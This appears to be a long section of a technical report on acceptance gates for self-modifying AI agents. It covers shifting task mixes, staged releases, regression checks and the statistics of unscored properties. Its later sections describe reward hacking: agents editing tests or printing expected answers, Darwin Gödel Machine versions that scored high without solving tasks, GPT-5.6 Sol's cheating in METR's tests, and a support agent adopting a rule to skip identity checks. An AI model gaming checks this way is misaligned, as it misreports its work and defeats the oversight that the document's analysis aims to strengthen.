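In the ImageNet results, the best model scored 82.9% on the old images, but no model got above 72.2% on the new ones. A gate that compared results on the new images with the stored 82.9% would reject even a version that was 10 points better than the incumbent. If the new images were easier than the old ones, almost any version would pass.

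The gate has to run the incumbent on the new tasks before comparing versions. If it also limits losses relative to an earlier version, such as the best one so far, it has to rerun that version too. Other saved versions may be worth rerunning, because one that scored lower on the old tasks could be the best on the new ones.

The customer-service system in *CARE* gets a new test, with a simulated case for each decision point, whenever the company revises its procedures. *CARE* states that results on tests for different versions of the procedures are not a controlled comparison.

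### Tasks that respond to the deployed version

Deploying a new version can change the tasks that arrive. If a support agent becomes good at handling refunds, more customers may ask it for refunds. Researchers call this effect *performative prediction*.

When the deployed version changes the mix of tasks it receives, the gate can end up switching back and forth between versions. In the opening example, suppose that type A makes up 70% of tasks while the incumbent is deployed. Once deployed, the new version solves type A problems so well that fewer people return with them, and their share falls to 40%.

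1. The gate compares the versions on the current mix and deploys the new one, which wins 78 to 74.
2. The mix shifts to 40% type A, and the new version's performance falls to 66%.
3. The gate compares them again, and now the old version wins 68 to 66 and returns to service.
4. The mix goes back to 70% type A, and the new version wins again.

Every decision is correct for the tasks at the time, but once the tasks have settled, the old version scores 74% and the new one 66%.

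Cai and colleagues distinguish between the gain on the current version's tasks and the gain after the tasks have adjusted. The two differ by at most ϱ, the total variation distance between the settled task mixes of the two versions. In the example, the gain is +4 points before the adjustment and −8 after it (66% against 74%), while the bound guarantees only that it is no lower than −26. Their proof also gives a tighter bound, which multiplies ϱ by the spread in the new version's success rates across tasks. Here that is 0.3 × 40 = 12 points, so the lower bound is 4 − 12 = −8, which is the actual gain.

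Using this as a guarantee requires a limit on ϱ before deployment, but the new version's task mix doesn't exist until people use it. Records of how the mix changed after earlier updates might give a rough idea of the limit if the next update is similar.

A lower success rate doesn't always mean customers are worse off. In this example, type A tasks became rarer because the new version solved more of them, so customers could benefit even though the agent succeeds less often on the remaining tasks.

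### Staged release

Running the new version on real users' tasks removes the mismatch, but if the gate wrongly accepted that version, some users get a worse one. A *staged release* gives the new version a small share of traffic at first and increases that share if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose customers rate 1,000 conversations a day. The incumbent succeeds in 70% of them and the new version in only 60%. At a 5% error rate, a test needs about 140 conversations with the new version to detect the problem 80% of the time. If the new version gets 5% of the traffic, the test takes about three days and causes about 14 extra failures. If it gets half, it handles 500 conversations on the first day and causes about 50 extra failures before anyone reads that day's results.

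A staged release limits how many people a bad version can reach before the results come in, so it helps most when the problem is severe or the feedback is slow. It doesn't reduce the number of conversations the test needs.

### Live comparison in CARE

*CARE* reports how a gate's offline scores compared with the reactions of real customers. The agent handles complaints for a food-delivery company in seven regions. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model, which it retrained five times on corrected versions of the model's own mistakes. (The paper calls GPT-5.4 the incumbent, but in the terms used here the incumbent is the latest version of the company's own model.)

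A new version must match or beat the deployed version on an offline score, which averages the percentage of simulated cases passed and the percentage without a confirmed fault in the conversation. The new version then serves part of the real traffic while GPT-5.4 serves the rest, and a person must approve the replacement. The previous version remains available as a fallback.

The paper reports offline scores for all six versions on the same 559 cases. The live result is the share of four- and five-star ratings, minus GPT-5.4's share in the same period.

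| Version | Offline score | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V0 | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| V4 | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 96.07 | +1.73 points |

The offline score never falls. Live satisfaction mostly follows the same order, but from V0 to V1 the satisfaction gap to GPT-5.4 widened by about 3.5 points while the offline score rose by 1.1.

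This could be a real reversal, but few customers left ratings in the early periods. V0's deficit has a p-value of 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If V1's result was about as noisy, the deficit widened by only about 1.2 standard errors from V0 to V1. The 6.3-point change from V0 to V5 is about two standard errors, so the agent probably did improve for real customers.

Comparing both models over the same weeks is a good design, because a holiday or a change in delivery times affects both. The engineers also changed the surrounding software between versions, but they made each change for both models at once. However, the live test compares each new version with GPT-5.4, while the gate chooses between the new version and the previous one. Nobody ran V0 and V1 side by side, so any comparison between them uses data from different weeks. Splitting the traffic between two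 successive versions would test the gate's decision directly.

The offline test also has a different task mix by design. It has one case for each decision point in the procedures, so a rare situation counts as much as a common one. Real traffic is far more concentrated. In one early sample, a single type of request made up 37.8% of conversations. Covering rare situations is a sensible way to find dangerous mistakes, but it makes the average score a poor estimate of average performance in deployment.

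V5's live results show the effect of the mix. V5 was 5.87 points ahead of GPT-5.4 on food quality complaints and 3.29 points behind on refunds and compensation, with the other reported types in between. If these differences are accurate, the earlier bound implies that V5 would keep its overall lead of 1.73 points under any shift affecting less than about 19% of conversations. But the lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.47), and the results by type are even less certain.

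### What live tests can miss

Live ratings are too scarce to replace the offline test. The standard error after 13 days is 2.1 points, so reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly nine times as many ratings, or almost four months' worth at the same rate. By then, the company would have trained several more versions. It can use a live comparison to catch a large drop, but it needs the offline test to detect smaller differences.

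Live tests also cannot show how a full release would change the tasks that customers send. Both versions receive requests from the same pool of customers, so the new version is not tested on the mix of tasks that its release would eventually produce.

Keeping a second model in service for comparison also costs money. According to *CARE*, serving all customers with the company's own model cuts the cost per order by 70.5%, while serving half of them cuts it by 35.8%. The saving is roughly proportional to that model's share of traffic, so leaving 10% of traffic with GPT-5.4 as a permanent comparison would reduce the saving by about 7 percentage points.

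The paper acknowledges several gaps in the evidence. The system's builders have not measured how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones. They test each version only under the current procedures, so they don't know how well a deployed version copes with procedures revised after its training. They train on mistakes from several versions of the procedures to help the model follow whichever version it receives, but they have not measured whether this works. This matters for drift because the procedures can change at any time, and until the next update the deployed model has to adapt by reading the new ones.

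If a live test goes badly, the team can return to the previous version. Rollback works best soon after a release, when the previous version's results are recent and the tasks have hardly changed. After several months, the old version may face procedures and requests it has never handled. Restoring it is then a new deployment, and the team needs to score it on current tasks like any other candidate.

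## What a rising score can leave out

A team can roll back a bad version only if it notices the problem. But a new version can be worse in ways that don't lower the score, even if the score has no noise and the evaluation tasks match the ones users bring.

### Repaired tasks and broken tasks

Suppose the incumbent solves 70 of 100 tasks and a new version solves 72. The new version may solve two more tasks and still solve the original 70, or it may solve 22 new tasks and fail 20 that the incumbent solved. A gate that compares totals treats these cases alike, although in the second case the agent now fails at tasks some users relied on it for. Edits commonly change the results on many tasks in both directions. In He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six.

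Cai and colleagues separate the two effects. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, G the average change in success on tasks it fails, and R the average change on tasks it solves. Then

J(new) − J(old) = Z × G + (1 − Z) × R

If the agent solves a task on some runs and fails it on others, the task counts towards both averages, in proportion to how often each happens. With a failure rate of 30%, a 20-point gain on the failed tasks can have these results:

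| Change on failed tasks | Change on solved tasks | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +20 points | 0 | +6.0 points |
| +20 points | −5 points | +2.5 points |
| +20 points | −10 points | −1.0 points |

A loss of 8.6 points on the solved tasks cancels the gain. As the agent improves, a smaller loss is enough. If the incumbent fails only 10% of tasks, the same 20-point gain on those tasks adds 2 points overall, and a loss of 2.2 points on the rest cancels it.

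Proposers work from the logs of failed runs, so those failures are a natural test for an edit. A gate that tested only those failures would measure a 20-point gain in every row of the table and accept all three versions.

Sorting tasks into solved and failed can also make chance differences look like real changes. The agent in the section on noise had an even chance of success on 40 of its 100 tasks. If it runs twice with no changes, the second run will typically appear to repair about ten tasks and break about ten others. Cai and colleagues avoid this by using the old results only to sort the tasks, then running both versions again on each one.

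### The Two-Gate rule and its ceiling

Cai and colleagues build an acceptance rule, Two-Gate, from this formula. The contribution from failed tasks, Z × G, must reach a minimum τ, and success rates on the solved tasks may change by at most δ on average. The rule also requires

τ > (1 − Z) × δ + an allowance for estimation error

so that the gain outweighs the largest loss that δ permits. With a failure rate of 30% and δ at 5 points, that loss is 3.5 points overall. Even with no estimation error, a new version has to gain nearly 12 points on the failed tasks to make up for it.

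The rule subtracts the full permitted loss from every version's gain, even if the version breaks nothing. This is why it stalls near the top of the scale, where few failures remain to repair. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, with δ at 5 points, the limits are:

| Incumbent's success rate | Largest possible gain | Permitted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30 points | 3.5 points |
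| 90% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| 95% | 5 points | 4.75 points |
| 96% | 4 points | 4.8 points |

At 96%, the rule would reject even a version that solved every task. The exact ceiling in this example is 1/1.05, or 95.2%.

Estimation error lowers the ceiling much further. Suppose the gate has 200 tasks, runs each version ten times per task, and allows a 5% error rate for each estimate. The error terms in the formula add up to about 105 points, so the rule can't accept anything. With a thousand runs per task, the ceiling would still be only about 69%. The largest term comes from a worst-case bound on the success rate for each task, which is very wide with ten runs.

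The measured change also includes noise. Suppose a new version behaves exactly like the agent above on the 60 tasks that agent solved. With ten runs of each version per task, the measured success rates would still differ by about 6 points on average, which is over the 5-point limit.

Cai and colleagues offer a second rule, Measured-margin, that subtracts the losses measured for the version under test instead of the largest permitted loss. If the incumbent solves 96% of tasks and a new version repairs half of the failures without breaking anything, this rule can accept the 2-point gain, given enough tests. But they prove that the number of runs any reliable test needs can grow at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap. In the design they analyse, halving the gap multiplies the total number of runs by about 16.

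Their experiment shows that a strict gate can miss useful edits. They generated 288 harness edits for an agent that solves data science problems from the DS-1000 benchmark. The gate used 48 validation tasks and accepted two of the edits. On separate audit tasks, between 26% and 39% of the edits met the same target, depending on how the proposer worked. That target allowed an average change of up to 50 points on solved tasks, so meeting it didn't prove that an edit was an overall improvement. But further runs confirmed that one rejected edit raised success on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points. The gate had rejected it because the estimated contribution from failed tasks, 14.6 points, had a lower confidence bound of 3.8, and the gate required 5.

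Even a rule that works as intended limits only the average loss. If success on the solved tasks changes by 2 points on average, a group that makes up 4% of them could lose 50 points. To protect small groups, Cai and colleagues propose applying the limit to the average over the most affected tasks, for example the top 5%. This covers every group at least that large, but in the worst case it requires about 20 times as much data.

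### Regression checks in practice

A *regression check* tests whether a new version still solves what the incumbent solved. *StraTune* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises a model's written instructions and tests each revision on 36 to 48 tasks, then on 119 to 240 others. The average score must rise on both sets. The system also counts losses, meaning tasks that the incumbent solved and the revision fails or does much worse on. It rejects a revision if losses clearly outnumber gains or, on the smaller set, if losses clearly make up more than half of the tasks the incumbent solved. "Clearly" means that the lower end of a confidence interval for the share of losses is above one half.

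This check catches only drastic losses. If the incumbent solved 18 tasks in the smaller set, a revision can fail 11 of them and still pass, as long as it solves 12 that the incumbent failed. On the larger set, the check has no effect on pass/fail tasks, because a version with a higher average already has more gains than losses. It can matter for graded scores. If ten solved tasks each drop by 0.1 and two failed tasks each rise by 0.9, the average goes up, but the check rejects the revision because it has ten losses and two gains.

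StraTune's regression check rejects a revision only if there is evidence of harm, while Two-Gate rejects a revision unless there is evidence that harm is limited. With little data, StraTune's check therefore passes almost every revision and Two-Gate passes almost none.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes an agent that trains a language model and sometimes edits its own harness. To test an edit, the system replays logged decisions with the new harness. The share of correct decisions must rise by at least 10 percentage points on a repair set, which contains the failure that prompted the edit. It may fall by at most 2 points on a buffer that includes past successes. If the buffer holds fewer than 50 decisions, one extra mistake on it is enough to reject the edit.

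If the two sets represent the agent's failed and successful decisions well, the decomposition implies that an edit that just meets both limits changes the overall share of correct decisions by 10Z − 2(1 − Z) points. This change is negative if fewer than one decision in six fails. In practice, the repair set focuses on one kind of failure, so the gain across all failures could be much smaller than 10 points.

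Liu and colleagues also ran their system without the larger set of tasks. The final instructions scored 40.3% instead of 65.9% on maths questions, and 47.9% instead of 56.4% on spreadsheet tasks. This supports testing on more tasks, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the regression check. Results also vary a lot between runs. Another run with the same sequence of search strategies but a different order of training tasks scored 51.7% on the maths questions.

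A stricter evaluation can also limit how much a system improves. When Liu and colleagues applied it to GEPA's rewrites, most failed, so the incumbent hardly changed. The final instructions solved 39.6% of the spreadsheet tasks, compared with 40.0% for the initial instructions and 52.5% for GEPA with its own search and evaluation.

### Properties that nobody scored

A regression check on solved tasks can't protect a property that the score leaves out. Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 30. A new version guesses on those 30 and gets five right. Its score rises from 70% to 75%, but it now gives 25 false answers where the old version gave none. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, the gate will favor versions that guess.

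Token use can rise in the same way, since a version that makes ten attempts at every task will often beat one that makes a single attempt. Some gates therefore count tokens as well as solved tasks.

Safety is harder to measure because serious failures can be rare. Suppose the incumbent deletes a user's files once in 1,000 tasks and a new version does so twice. Even if the score counts every deletion as a failed task, the difference is only 0.1 points, so a tiny improvement elsewhere hides it. A separate safety test of 100 tasks would find no deletions by the new version 82% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 runs without a deletion.

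Unsafe behaviour can also come from a lesson that was reasonable when the agent learned it. Suppose a support agent once skips an identity check because a manager has approved the exception, then writes a general instruction to skip the check. The agent resolves more cases, so its score rises. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, argue that evidence that a lesson is useful doesn't authorise its wider reuse. Their model of the loop therefore has a usefulness score and a separate condition for safety and authorisation, though the condition covers only the requirements that somebody has thought to include. They also cite research in which experience from harmless tasks made web agents and embodied agents less safe.

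Extra measurements are useful even if the gate never uses them. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview*, progress had stalled on two tests of reading long texts, and the total scores did not show why. The agent then measured how often the model's answers ran past the length limit and found that 31% did. It traced the problem to new training examples that lacked the written reasoning found in the original data. After it added reasoning to those examples, the share fell to 8% and the scores rose by about 3 points on both tests.

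### When no measure may fall

One response is to score every property and require that none gets worse. Self-Harness applies a rule like this to its two sets of tasks. Under such a rule, the earlier proof holds for each score separately, so no recorded score can fall.

However, with several measures, there may be no best version:

| Version | Tasks solved | Runs without a safety fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
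| Incumbent | 60% | 90% |
| X | 70% | 92% |
| Y | 80% | 91% |

Both X and Y improve on the incumbent. If the proposer writes X first, the gate accepts it and then rejects Y for having more safety faults. If Y comes first, the gate accepts it and then rejects X for solving fewer tasks. The final version therefore depends on the order of the proposals. With a single exact score, this could happen only if two versions tied for best.

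The more measures there are, the more often the incumbent stays. If an edit is equally likely to raise or lower each of five unrelated measures, only one edit in 32 lowers none of them. Noise makes the incumbent stay even more often, as it does when a gate tests each type of task separately. The table shows how often a better version passes when the incumbent scores 60% on every measure. Its figures are based on the assumptions that each measure has its own 100 tasks, all results are independent, and ties pass.

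| Number of measures | 3 points better on all of them | 10 points better on one, equal on the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69% | 94% |
| 2 | 48% | 50% |
| 3 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 3% | under 1% |

Real measures often come from the same runs and tend to rise and fall together, so the rejection rate should be lower than this. Allowing a small loss on each measure also lowers the rate, but the losses can build up over many rounds.

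Combining the measures into one number makes all versions comparable again. If each percentage point of safety faults cancels two points of tasks solved, X gets 54 and Y gets 62, so Y wins. But a version that solved 90% of tasks with faults in 13% of runs would get 64 and beat Y. A fixed minimum for safety prevents this trade. If the gate requires at least 90% of runs to be free of faults and then maximises tasks solved, it ends up with Y whichever version comes first. The recorded share of fault-free runs can still fall from 92% to 90%, but no lower.

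### High scores without the work

So far, the new versions have solved the tasks counted in their scores. But an agent may also pass the check without solving the task. A coding agent might edit the tests for its program, which changes S and breaks the first condition of the proof. It might instead write a program that prints the expected answers. S then stays the same and the proof still holds, but the recorded score no longer reflects useful work.

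Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that some versions of the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine received a high score without solving the problem the score was supposed to measure. They call this *objective hacking*. It happened more often when the agent could see the functions that checked its work.

The keep-the-incumbent rule can make a hack permanent. If one proposal in 100 contains a hack that scores 100%, there is a 63% chance that at least one such proposal appears in 100 rounds. Once the gate deploys it, no version without the hack can score higher. Statistical tests don't prevent this, because the hack's advantage is large and consistent. PACE would accept the new version after eight tasks that only it "solved".

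A recent evaluation shows how much a result can depend on the treatment of cheating. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. The model was not modifying itself, but a gate's score for it would also depend on how cheating was treated.

METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. R&D World gives three estimates:

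| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, from the same model on the same tasks, and METR doesn't consider any of the estimates a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that discarding the attempts also removes data from some of the most informative tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, since only five of the 228 tasks in the set are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

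A gate comparing this model with an incumbent whose time horizon was 16 hours would keep the incumbent if cheating counted as failure and replace it if cheating counted as success. For a self-modifying system, counting cheating as failure is better because known tricks then bring no advantage.

Counting cheating as failure works only when the cheating is detected. Suppose two versions each solve 60% of tasks honestly and cheat on another 20%. If the detector catches all of the first version's cheating and half of the second's, they score 60% and 70%. The gate then selects the second version, whose cheating is harder to detect.

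### An evaluator outside the system's reach

The usual answer is to keep the evaluator where the agent can't change it. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview*, the agent can edit its prompts, skills, tool interfaces, memory rules and the rules for choosing what to observe. It can't edit the evaluator, the main benchmark, the acceptance checks or the records of past experiments. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent also can't edit the code that maintains the archive and chooses parents, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting it do so in future work.

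The boundary between what the system can edit and what stays fixed needs careful placement. In *Sage-Evolve-Preview*, the system looks for recurring failures in the experiment records, then tests edits on those cases. If an edit to a memory rule caused the agent to record fewer failures of some kind, later tests could miss those failures even though the evaluator had not changed.

A protected evaluator keeps S the same function in every round, as the proof requires, but it doesn't make S a good measure. The program that prints the expected answers never touches the evaluator, so protecting the evaluator doesn't stop it. Hiding the checks makes such tricks harder to find, but a proposer can still find one by chance, and the gate will keep it.

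Cai and colleagues calculate that if the reward for any output differs from its real value by at most ε, a guaranteed gain of γ in expected reward means a gain of at least γ − 2ε in real value. The error is subtracted twice because the reward can be off by ε for both the old version and the new one. If rewards are off by at most 3 points, for example, a guaranteed gain of 10 points means a real gain of at least 4. Over a whole run, the 2ε is subtracted only once, from the total gain between the first version and the last.

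Objective hacking makes this bound useless, because ε has to cover every output that any version might produce. If one of those outputs gets full marks but is worth nothing, ε is 100 points, and no possible gain is large enough to guarantee a real improvement.

A team can still check how often the score is wrong for the version it plans to deploy. If reviewers examine 50 randomly chosen successes and find no false ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of that version's successes are false. They would have to repeat the review for each new version, since an edit may introduce a new way to produce false successes. Many of the gains that gates accept are also smaller than 6 points, so a review of this size may not show whether those gains are real.
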